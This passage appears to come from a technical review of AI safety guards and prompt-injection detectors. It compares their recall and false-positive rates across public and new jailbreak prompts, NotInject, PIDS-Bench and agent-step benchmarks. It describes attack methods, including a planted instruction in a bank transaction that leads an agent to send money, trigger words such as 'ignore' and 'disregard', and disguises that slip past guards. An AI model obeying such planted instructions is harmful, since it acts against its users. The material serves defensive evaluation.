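The fall is hard to see in the overall score because the new prompts are only a tenth of the set. Qwen3Guard was right on 1,183 public prompts and 49 new ones, or 1,232 of 1,445 (85.3%). A fall of 57 points on the new prompts lowered its overall score by less than six points. If it had got every new prompt wrong, it would still have scored 81.9% and come second.

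On the new prompts alone, Qwen3Guard comes fifth and LlamaGuard-3-1B moves from sixth place to first. This order is uncertain because the 95% Wilson interval for 49 correct out of 145 runs from about 27% to 42%, and LlamaGuard-3-1B classified only two more prompts correctly than Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young compared the guards using McNemar's paired test only on the pooled prompts, so their order on the new prompts is untested.

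### A different mix of harmful and harmless prompts

The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. (Young's list of sources includes 100 more harmless prompts, but only 500 fits his totals.) The new set has 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. A guard that allowed everything would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a gap of nearly 32 points even though it behaved identically on both. LlamaGuard-7B behaves almost the same way, blocking only 4.5% of harmful prompts, and its gap is 31 points.

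Comparing recall on the two sets removes the effect of the mix. Young doesn't report recall for each set, but his other figures confine it to a narrow range. Qwen3Guard blocked 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, which is 767. It was right on 49 new prompts, and at most 10 of those were harmless, so it blocked between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts. The other 718 to 728 blocks were on the 800 public ones. The same calculation for each guard gives:

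| Guard | Gap in accuracy (points) | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-7B | 31 | 4–5% | 3–6% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
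| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Young concludes that all the guards do substantially worse on new attacks, but recall is clearly that much worse for only five of them. The two larger Llama Guards had about the same low recall on public attacks as on new ones, and their accuracy gaps come almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The mix explains none of Qwen3Guard's gap, because that model was right on about 91% of both the harmful and the harmless public prompts.

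### Why the smallest gap is a poor guide

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B where new attacks are likely. But a small gap between scores on public and new prompts can also mean that a guard does badly on both. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B blocked about half of the harmful prompts in each set and failed to clear a third of the harmless ones. A guard that blocked everything would score 93.1% on the new prompts, higher than any of the ten guards, and would have a negative gap. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B got only four fewer new prompts right than the 3.2 version and cleared 88% of the harmless prompts, so it looks like the better choice on this evidence.

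Some of the 3.2 version's errors may come from the test set-up. Young reports that it flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and allowed only 12.5%. For the remaining 38% or so, it apparently gave no verdict that his parsing program could read. In 11.1% of all its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. In *AprielGuard* (2025), ServiceNow's report on its own guard, the same version caught 79% of jailbreaks from the collection that supplied most of Young's public attacks. If it had scored that high on the public prompts in Young's test, the gap between its scores on public and new prompts would have been much larger.

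### Contamination, style or difficulty

Three explanations remain for why recall fell for five of the guards. Their developers may have trained them on the public prompts, which is called contamination. The guards may have learned the style of public attacks without being trained on these particular prompts. Or the new prompts may be harder.

Contamination is plausible because the public attacks are old and widely copied. About 500 come from a collection of jailbreaks that users posted in 2022 and 2023. According to *AttentionDefense* (2025), these prompts are well known, and many safeguards check for them first. Another 200 come from the jackhhao dataset, and *AprielGuard* notes that its jailbreaks were drawn from the same collection. So about seven in eight of the public harmful prompts come from one source, and a guard trained on that source would have an advantage on them.

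The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million training examples, partly labelled by people and partly synthetic, but does not list the sources of the seed prompts, so nobody outside Alibaba can check whether they include the public jailbreaks.

Contamination can't fully explain the results for guards in general, though. The guards' average error rate was 56.9% on the old jailbreaks, compared with 8.9% to 27.8% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of plain harmful requests. If most of the developers had trained on the old jailbreaks, the training helped little.

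A guard can also adapt to public benchmarks without training on their prompts. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, points out that developers keep the methods that raise the score on a popular benchmark, which has the same effect as overusing a validation set. A prompt's style can also matter more than its subject. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) held out four risk topics from the training data of a small guard. The guard did about as well on three of them as with full training, but its accuracy fell to 62.2% on the fourth, copyright violations. All the prompts came from a single dataset, so the unseen ones shared the style of the training prompts.

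Young's description of the prompts most directly supports difficulty as the explanation. The JailbreakBench requests are openly harmful, while most of the new prompts present a request as business, research, fiction or a personal emergency. Young also acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to work. The new prompts therefore differ from the JailbreakBench requests in both novelty and difficulty.

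His results allow a rough check on whether newness or disguise caused the guards to fail. The breakdown of errors covers 105 of the new prompts, nearly all of them disguised in one of these ways, and the guards were right on only about 15% of them. To reach their published accuracy on all 145, they must have been right on between 76% and 92% of the other 40. Those 40 were just as new, but they consisted of direct attempts to override instructions, plain dangerous requests, messages about mental-health crises and the ten harmless prompts. If the estimate is right, newness alone was not enough to defeat the guards. The estimate is rough because the breakdown seems to pool nine guards instead of ten, and its error rate on harmless prompts is 17.4%, compared with 12.2% in the main results. A diagram in the paper also gives detection rates of 3% to 50% for the new categories, which conflicts with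 the estimate unless the diagram leaves out these 40 prompts.

Even this check does not settle whether contamination affected the results. The old jailbreaks are also disguised, mostly as role-play, yet Qwen3Guard blocked about 90% of the public attacks. It may have learned to recognise disguises in general, or only the ones used in these attacks.

Some of the new labels are debatable as well. One prompt in the boundary category asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and Young counts allowing it as a miss. In another, a bereaved customer asks for a late refund. Young reports almost perfect agreement among the annotators (a kappa of 0.89), but they were not applying each guard's own policy. Google built ShieldGemma to detect four kinds of harm (sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment), and a refund request doesn't fall under any of them.

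Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which users can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Young doesn't report which mode he used, and the choice can greatly change the results. In ServiceNow's tests, strict mode caught 69% of the attacks in one public set, Gandalf, and loose mode caught 2%.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Young acknowledges that his design can't prove contamination. A better design would take requests from the public set and rewrite each one twice, once plainly and once inside a business or research story. It would do the same with harmless requests, in the same proportions as in the public set. A guard that failed on the plain rewrites would have depended on the wording or style of the originals. If it failed only on the disguised versions, difficulty would be the more likely cause. The harmless requests would also show whether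 a guard that blocks more disguised attacks simply blocks more of anything written in business language. Young's ten harmless prompts are too few for that, since one mistake moves the error rate by ten percentage points.

Determining whether a guard memorised the public prompts or was only trained on prompts in a similar style requires its training data. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that lists the training data of various guards, names specific datasets for WildGuard and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, so outsiders could search those datasets for Young's public prompts. It lists only in-house data for Qwen3Guard, and one public dataset plus in-house data for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

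The simplest search looks for shared runs of words. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) did this for a guard trained on agent runs and found no ten-word run shared between its training data and test sets. That rules out verbatim copies but not paraphrases. *StepGuard* (2026), which introduces the step-level guard of that name, instead used an embedding model to find the most similar training example for each test case. It found little overlap in the users' instructions and more in the tool descriptions. Similarity alone doesn't show that overlap raised the score, so the researchers also tested a model trained on filtered data, which did not do systematically worse.

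Text searches will not find derivative contamination, the term *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) uses for cases where the test items are newly written but the material behind them was in the training data. A new prompt modelled on a famous jailbreak could be an example.

Retraining is the clearest way to tell whether leaked test items raised a model's score. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) fine-tuned the same starting model twice on equal amounts of data, with test items included only once, so that any difference in score came from the leaked items. Guard developers could run this test with the old jailbreaks, but outsiders could not run it for Qwen3Guard without its training data.

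### Later tests of the same guards

Young withheld his detailed prompt templates to prevent misuse, so nobody else can rerun the test exactly. The closest later test is ServiceNow's. It ran several of the same guards, and the newer Llama Guard 4, on public safety benchmarks and on 4,326 private agent runs, and reported recall and FPR separately. These are the figures for detecting unsafe content:

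| Guard | Recall, public | FPR, public | Recall, private | FPR, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 94% | 18% | 25% | 2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 90% | 15% | 28% | 1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 86% | 13% | 86% | 83% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 68% | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 67% | 6% | 21% | 32% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 52% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| AprielGuard-8B | 89% | 11% | 77% | 2% |

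Recall again fell steeply for most of the guards, and this time the mix of cases cannot explain the drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B kept its recall of 86%, but only by also blocking 83% of the safe runs. The effect of novelty still can't be separated from that of other changes, because the private cases are long records of agents using tools, which most of these guards were not made to judge. AprielGuard's result is less impressive than it looks because ServiceNow produced both its training data and the private test.

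Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B also looks worse on other harmless text. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which presents a competing classifier, reports that the Granite model blocked 54.9% of 532 harmless items from the public dataset BeaverTails. In Young's test, where nearly all the harmless prompts were ordinary conversations, the Granite model got 12% wrong.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall for an older guard, protectai-v2, whose F1 went from 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data to 0.000 on JailbreakBench. The paper attributes this to memorisation. But protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, and the JailbreakBench items are plain harmful requests with no injected instructions, so it could score zero while working as intended.

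Developers still compare newer guards on public prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 92.1 on seven public benchmarks for its larger input guard. Alibaba reports 90.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B on the same seven, using the better of the model's two modes for each benchmark. Young's results give little reason to expect a two-point lead on public prompts to carry over to new ones.

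## Harmless prompts that look like attacks: NotInject and PIDS-Bench

Young's new prompts included only ten harmless ones, too few to measure how often a guard blocks harmless text. NotInject has 339 harmless prompts that resemble prompt injections, and the hard-benign part of PIDS-Bench has 1,472. Both sets measure only false positives because they contain no attacks.

### How Li and Liu built NotInject

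Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, suspected that injection detectors react to single words such as "ignore". To find such words, they ranked all the words in a collection of injection attacks by frequency, did the same for a collection of ordinary prompts, and subtracted one rank from the other:

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

Here R_b(w) is the rank of word w in the ordinary prompts and R_m(w) is its rank in the attacks, where rank 1 is the most frequent word. A word ranked 2,000th in the ordinary prompts and 50th in the attacks has a difference of 1,950, which makes it a strong candidate. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed candidates it classified as unrelated to attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated how often each remaining word occurs in attacks, from 1 (rarely) to 5 (frequently), and Li and Liu kept the words with an average rating above 3.

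GPT-4o-mini used the resulting list of 113 trigger words to write 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. It then checked the sentences for injected instructions, and people reviewed them all. Li and Liu illustrate the problem with a programmer asking whether to ignore a warning in some code.

They tested existing guards and their own guard, InjecGuard, on NotInject, on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks:

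| Guard | FPR, NotInject | FPR, ordinary prompts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

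Li and Liu note that the first four guards, all with public models, classify fewer than 60% of the NotInject prompts correctly, close to the 50% that random guessing would score. Random guessing is a poor baseline here, because a guard that allows every prompt scores 100%. Llama Guard 3 comes close to allowing everything, and it misses more than two-thirds of the attacks.

The first three guards also block about two-thirds or more of ordinary prompts, so trigger words can't be the main reason for their errors. ProtectAI v2 provides better evidence that trigger words cause errors. It blocked 14% of ordinary prompts, 24% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. But some of the increase may come from the topic, because technical questions make up 16 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 41 of those with three.

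A cleaner test adds a trigger word to a harmless prompt and changes nothing else. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that a single trigger token raised false refusals by up to 50%. The paper tested language models that were themselves trained to resist prompt attacks, not separate guards, but both are trained on similar attack data.

Newer guards for harmful content in general do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a competing guard, IBM's Granite guard blocked 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard blocked none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% (four sentences) of those with three. These low rates don't mean the guards can detect injections, as Llama Guard 3's recall in the table shows.

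Li and Liu warn that NotInject may not cover the variety of real harmless inputs, particularly in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. It could therefore underestimate how often guards block legitimate requests in those fields.

### Training against trigger words

Li and Liu tried to fix this problem through training, and their results show how closely missed attacks and false positives are linked. They first trained a guard on 20 public datasets, and it blocked 24.8% of the harmless prompts in NotInject. They then added 435 attacks in formats that were rare in the training data, such as e-mails, tables and log files. Recall rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of NotInject prompts blocked also rose, to 35.7%.

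To find the words that caused these errors, Li and Liu gave the guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the guard flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the guard from scratch with these sentences included. They called the new guard InjecGuard, then renamed it PIGuard in the conference version of the work, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its FPR on NotInject was 12.7%, and its recall rose slightly to 77.4%.

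The improvement is probably smaller on other harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added training sentences and NotInject using the same instructions, so the two sets share a style even though their trigger words come from different lists. Li and Liu also tested the guard on hard negatives from PINT, a benchmark by the security company Lakera, where the added sentences lowered the FPR only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

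The number of added sentences also matters. Increasing it from 500 to 2,000 reduced the share of NotInject prompts that the guard blocked from 25.4% to 7.4%, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 80.6% to 71.1%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the highest average accuracy, but they calculated that average on the same test sets they used for the final results. InjecGuard's scores are therefore slightly inflated even for these sets.

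### PIDS-Bench: curated and external prompts

NotInject can't show whether guards make the same mistakes on prompts that weren't written as tests, so Shire and Kim used two kinds of harmless prompt in PIDS-Bench. The 600 curated prompts follow fixed guidelines and fall into eight equal families, including security education, attack analysis, guardrail design and harmless role-play. The 872 external prompts come from public collections, with 664 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly. Shire and Kim selected them with a topic filter for security, system prompts, instructions or model behaviour, without using any detector's output.

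Shire and Kim froze all the test files and published a checksum for each, so any later change can be detected. They also separated the seed families, which keeps rewordings of training prompts out of the ordinary test set. The hard-benign prompts share no text with the training data.

Shire and Kim tested seven detectors. They trained three themselves: a logistic regression on the frequencies of single words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI are ready-made injection detectors. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B have a broader purpose and are included for comparison. The F1 column shows results on the ordinary test set, which comes from the same sources as the training data for the first three detectors. For those three, the table uses a threshold of 0.5 and averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

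| Detector | F1, ordinary test | FPR, external prompts | FPR, curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa blocks only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary test, but nearly a third of the external ones. At the thresholds Shire and Kim fixed on the validation set, it blocks 32.8% of the external ones, so using 0.5 instead makes little difference.

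Wrong labels can explain only a small part of a 31% false positive rate. The first author reviewed 200 of the hard-benign prompts and found three that were not clearly harmless. A second annotator, who saw neither the first author's labels nor the detectors' verdicts, agreed on 199 of the 200. Both annotators belonged to the project, but the conclusion would hold even if there were several times as many wrong labels.

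The detectors also rank differently on the two kinds of prompt. ProtectAI v2 blocks 41.0% of the curated prompts, close to its 43.4% on NotInject, but only 8.3% of the external ones. Testing it only on prompts written for a test would therefore greatly overestimate its errors on collected prompts. The logistic regression, by contrast, makes more errors on the external prompts than on the curated ones.

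### What the blocked prompts have in common

The logistic regression gives each word its own coefficient, so we can see directly which words drive its scores. Apart from common words such as "and" and "the", the words with the largest positive coefficients include "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". These words are also common in harmless text about AI. The detector gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would protect a legal research tool against role-hijacking.

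A guard that catches almost no attacks can still block harmless prompts that use this vocabulary. A short list of patterns that Shire and Kim included as a reference blocked only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but 22.9% of the hard-benign prompts.

Phrasing also matters. Shire and Kim marked external prompts that assign a role ("act as a..."), set up a fiction ("imagine you are...") or give a command such as running a script. DeBERTa blocked 59.1% of the marked prompts and 24.7% of the rest. These rates and the overall rate of 31.4% imply that about a fifth of the external prompts were marked, so most of the false positives were on prompts without such phrasing.

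DeBERTa's block rate also varied with the source of the prompts. It blocked 37.0% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. Its training data included reworded prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly, but nothing from LMSYS-Chat-1M. This may explain some of the difference, although the collections also differ in content. Shire and Kim find that source and phrasing each have an effect when they control for the other, and that phrasing has the stronger effect.

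The "one third" result also depends on the mix of sources, because LMSYS-Chat-1M supplies 76% of the external prompts. If each collection had equal weight, DeBERTa's FPR would be 20%.

### Why a different threshold does not help

Raising the threshold was not enough to fix the false positives. Shire and Kim tested thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps for each of the five training runs, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and an FPR of at most 10% on the external prompts.

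| Detector | Thresholds chosen on validation data | Lowest external FPR with F1 ≥ 0.95 | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.010 to 0.904 | 22.6% | 15.0% to 31.1% |
| Logistic regression | 0.518 | 24.1% | identical runs |
| DistilBERT | 0.112 to 0.664 | 27.7% | 12.3% to 38.8% |

In one of the DeBERTa runs, 62.8% of the hard-benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Only about 5% fell in between, so moving the threshold across the middle of the range changes few decisions. A threshold high enough to clear the harmless prompts near the top would also let through many attacks. Temperature scaling, a common way to make scores better match real probabilities, doesn't help either, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

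The result depends partly on the F1 requirement. Even a detector with no false positives needs a recall of 90.5% to reach an F1 of 0.95, since 2 × 0.905 / (1 + 0.905) = 0.95. Shire and Kim also tried dropping this requirement and choosing the threshold using the hard-benign labels, which no developer could do fairly. DistilBERT could then reach an FPR of 5% on the whole hard-benign set, but with a recall of 78.9%. A company that accepts missing about one attack in five might choose such a setting.

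The full sweep covers only the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained. ProtectAI v2 meets the 10% limit on external prompts at its default threshold, but its F1 at that threshold is 0.904. Tuning the threshold on the validation set raises its F1 to only 0.929, so ProtectAI v2 doesn't meet both conditions either.

### Training on hard negatives

Shire and Kim changed the training data, since the threshold was not the problem. They added 419 curated hard negatives with security-related language and retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT five times each with all other settings unchanged. They built the added prompts only from training material and removed any that duplicated a test prompt.

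| Measure | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary test | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| FPR, all hard-benign prompts | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |
| FPR, curated prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| FPR, external prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1, specialised fields | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

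The problem almost disappeared on the curated prompts. On the external prompts, DeBERTa did no better than before and DistilBERT improved by seven points, but the five DistilBERT runs varied too much to establish that this improvement is real (p = 0.13 in a paired test).

The overall FPR fell by half because 41% of the hard-benign prompts are curated. It would have fallen further if the test had more curated prompts, and would hardly have changed for DeBERTa if it had none. A developer who looked only at the overall FPR would wrongly conclude that the added training had halved the problem.

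This is probably because the added training prompts resemble the curated test prompts. After the retraining, the curated test was close to in-distribution, while the external prompts still came from other sources. Similarly, Fomin's probes blocked far fewer Enron e-mails when their training data included other e-mails from that dataset.

Adding more prompts of the same kind didn't help. Shire and Kim repeated the experiment with 100, 200, 300 and 419 hard negatives, and the FPR on external prompts showed no consistent change. The added prompts also made both detectors slightly worse on text from specialised fields.

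Retraining with hard negatives from the public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim leave that to future work. Testing this would also require holding out a collection, for example by training on OpenAssistant and Dolly and testing on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Some evidence suggests that generated training data can help more widely. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained a guard on generated examples that take account of the context in which a prompt appears. They report large reductions in both missed attacks and false positives on their own datasets, and good results on external benchmarks. But Shire and Kim point out that the harmless prompts in CAPTURE, like those in NotInject, come from a language model and contain deliberately chosen trigger words. A low FPR on them is therefore comparable to the curated result in PIDS-Bench, and doesn't show how the guard would treat collected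 prompts.

### Legal texts, program code and new formats

Harmless text can also cause errors because its subject is unfamiliar. PIDS-Bench includes 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks in each of four fields: medicine, law, finance and programming. The harmless texts come from existing collections, such as judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks in the vocabulary of each field. Shire and Kim give separate results by field for two detectors:

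| Field | DistilBERT, FPR | DistilBERT, recall | Logistic regression, FPR | Logistic regression, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Programming | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

DistilBERT misses more than half of the attacks in programming and blocks a quarter of the harmless texts in law. Its F1 of 0.889 over all four fields doesn't show either problem. The legal figure has a standard deviation of nearly 20 points between training runs, so one run could produce a usable legal filter and another a very poor one. The logistic regression has the same FPR on legal texts in every run.

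Shire and Kim also reformatted 333 of the hard-benign prompts in three ways. DeBERTa, whose FPR on the unchanged hard-benign set was 38.3%, blocked 71.9% of the prompts when they were inside JSON, 79.6% when they were surrounded by padding text, and 91.8% when they followed a prefix that resembled a system instruction. The prefix result needs some caution because nobody independently checked that the prompts were still harmless with the prefix, and text that imitates a system instruction is arguably suspicious. The other two changes are easier to defend as harmless, since tools often return JSON and documents often surround a request with other text.

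All three trained detectors caught over 96% of attacks obfuscated by altering their characters, but the training data contains similar alterations.

### The same guards with easier and harder harmless prompts

The PIDS-Bench results come mainly from specialised injection detectors. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a similar effect in guards for harmful content. They mainly studied how many of a protected system's refusals come from the guard and how many from the model behind it. As part of that work, they counted how many requests each of three guards blocked from sets of 100 harmful requests, 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 harmless requests chosen from a deliberately difficult set. The last two columns show recall minus FPR, so a guard that blocks at random would score about zero.

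| Guard | Harmful, blocked | Ordinary harmless, blocked | Hard harmless, blocked | Difference, ordinary set | Difference, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 13 | 78 | 87 | 22 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 14 | 76 | 85 | 23 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 1 | 10 | 80 | 71 |

The harmful requests are the same in both comparisons, so the entire change comes from the harmless ones. WildGuard is slightly ahead of Llama Guard 3 with ordinary harmless requests but far behind with hard ones. However, Llama Guard 3 misses 19 of the harmful requests, so its low FPR may partly reflect a general tendency to allow more. Each set has only 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but a change from 13 to 78 is far too large to be chance.

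Changing the test set can also change which type of detector looks best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors that rely on word frequencies, meaning, structural signs of an attack or fine-tuned language models. The fine-tuned models did best overall, but a simple word-based detector was competitive on the set with hard negatives. That is surprising if hard negatives are meant to defeat detectors that rely on words. But Akinrele and Gowda also set out to cover different kinds of attack, so the change in ranking could come from the attacks rather than the harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is easier to interpret because they kept the harmful requests the same.

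### Stress tests and error rates in use

All these results may overstate how often guardrails flag harmless prompts in deployment, because few people ask an assistant about prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues describe results on their hard set as a worst case, not the rate to expect in deployment, and Shire and Kim say much the same about theirs.

The rate in use depends on how common difficult prompts are. If s is the share of harmless requests that resemble the stress set, then

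FPR in use = s × FPR on the stress set + (1 − s) × FPR on ordinary prompts.

DeBERTa's false positive rate (FPR) is 31.4% on the external prompts and 1.2% on ordinary ones. In an office where one harmless request in a thousand concerns such topics, the overall FPR would be about 1.3%, and almost all the blocked requests would be ordinary ones. In a security team where one in five does, it would be about 7.3%, and most of the blocked requests would be about the team's own subject. An average over all customers would not show this difference.

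The calculation assumes that the team's requests resemble the external prompts as a whole. The team's FPR would be about 1.9% if its requests were more like the Dolly prompts, and about 8.4% if they were more like the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts. A company therefore needs to know what its difficult requests look like as well as how many there are.

A stress test can still find a failure that the ordinary test misses. DeBERTa scored an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test, but the external prompts showed that it can block requests to explain or prevent an attack. They don't measure how often such requests occur. The topic filter chose the prompts without reference to any detector's mistakes, so the high FPR on them can't be a result of collecting known errors.

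A low FPR on a stress test is weaker evidence than a high one. After the extra training, DeBERTa blocked only 0.1% of the curated prompts but still blocked 31.0% of the external ones. If Shire and Kim had tested only curated prompts, the retrained detector would have appeared to block almost no harmless prompts. They say that to estimate the FPR in actual use, a company would need either real traffic with verified harmless labels or an estimate of how often security-related requests occur in its own application.

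## Tool names and markers that predict the labels: two agent benchmarks

The guards in the last three sections mostly judged prompts. A guard that judges tool calls also receives the tool's name, the list of available tools and everything the agent has done so far. In a benchmark, any of these can predict the label, much as the source of a prompt could in Fomin's collection. Demirkiran and Ernstberger looked for such shortcuts in two sets of agent steps and then tested whether guards react to them.

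### TS-Bench and how its makers labelled the steps

Both sets belong to TS-Bench, which Mou, Xue and colleagues built to test guards on single tool calls before the calls run (*ToolSafe*, 2026). They recorded language-model agents working on tasks from existing benchmarks and labelled each step safe, controversial or unsafe. A guard receives the user's request, the earlier steps, the proposed call and the tool descriptions.

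AgentDojo-Traj has 1,220 steps, 352 of them unsafe. Its tasks come from *AgentDojo* (2024), which has four domains: office work (e-mail, calendar and files), Slack, banking and travel. In one banking task, a user asks how much they spent on a friend's New Year's gift, and the agent lists the recent transactions. The subject line of one transaction contains a planted instruction, between INFORMATION tags, to send a small payment to another account first. The agent then calls send_money. Listing the transactions is safe, but making the payment is unsafe.

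AgentHarm-Traj has 731 steps from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which the harmful instructions come from the user. In one example, the user asks for a fake video of two politicians and a post that presents it as real. Mou and colleagues label the video-generation step "controversial" and the posting step "unsafe". In their strict mode, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger also use, controversial steps count as unsafe, so the set has 525 unsafe steps and 206 safe ones.

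The labelling rules create some of the shortcuts. In AgentHarm-Traj, every step that serves a harmful request is labelled controversial or unsafe, and every step that serves a harmless one is labelled safe. The strict label therefore depends only on the request, so a guard could get every step right without looking at the tool call. In AgentDojo-Traj, a step that serves the attacker is labelled unsafe if it changes something, such as an account balance. Mou and colleagues excluded attack steps that change nothing because their effects are ambiguous. This is a sensible way to avoid doubtful labels, but it also means that a tool that only reads data is never labelled unsafe.

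### A check for copied text

Mou and colleagues also trained a guard, TS-Guard, on 2,193 other steps. Of these, 673 come from AgentAlign, a collection of harmful and harmless agent tasks, and 1,520 from three domains of Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark of attacks on agents. TS-Guard writes a short analysis of each step, predicts whether the request is malicious and whether an attack caused the call, and rates the call's harmfulness as 0, 0.5 or 1. Of the guards they tested, it had the highest F1 on both AgentDojo-Traj (0.862) and AgentHarm-Traj (0.902).

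To check that the test steps did not repeat the training steps, they used an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. For each test step, they found the most similar training step and treated a similarity below 0.9 as a sign of no leakage. When they compared requests and tool descriptions together, the highest similarity was 0.854 for AgentDojo-Traj and 0.861 for AgentHarm-Traj. About 1.5% of the AgentDojo-Traj steps reached 0.9 or more when they compared requests alone.

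This makes it unlikely that TS-Guard did well by memorising requests. It doesn't rule out shortcuts, mainly because a shortcut can work on texts that have little in common. The check also left out the earlier steps, which contain the planted message and its tags.

Mou and colleagues label an ASB step safe if it uses a normal tool, and controversial or unsafe if it uses one of the benchmark's attack tools, so the type of tool determines the strict label of every step. About half of the attack tools have openly malicious names, such as DiagnosisDataLeak. A guard that learned to block tools with such names in the three training domains would also do well in the medical domain, even though the tools there are different. TS-Guard's F1 on the seven ASB domains kept for testing was 0.948, its best result. Blocking tools with openly malicious names is reasonable, but it would not stop the attack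 in the banking example, which uses an ordinary payment tool. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not audit the ASB steps.

### Crude rules that predict the labels

Demirkiran and Ernstberger ask three questions about a suspected cue. Can a crude rule based almost entirely on the cue predict the labels? Do a guard's decisions correlate with the cue? Does the guard's decision change when only the cue changes? A yes to one question justifies asking the next but doesn't answer it.

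The table shows how well two cues, the INFORMATION tags and the tool's name, predict the labels in AgentDojo-Traj, with TS-Guard for comparison. Some of the recall and FPR figures are calculated from the published F1, accuracy and counts.

| Rule or guard | Recall | FPR | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if the tags appear in the history | 100% | 37% | 0.687 | 0.815 |
| Block if the tags appear and the tool's name starts with one of 11 verbs | 97% | 18% | 0.802 | 0.894 |
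| Tool-name lookup, interactions held out | 88% | 3% | 0.901 | 0.925 |
| Tool-name lookup, domains held out | 39% | 7% | 0.495 | 0.658 |
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% | 0.862 | 0.911 |

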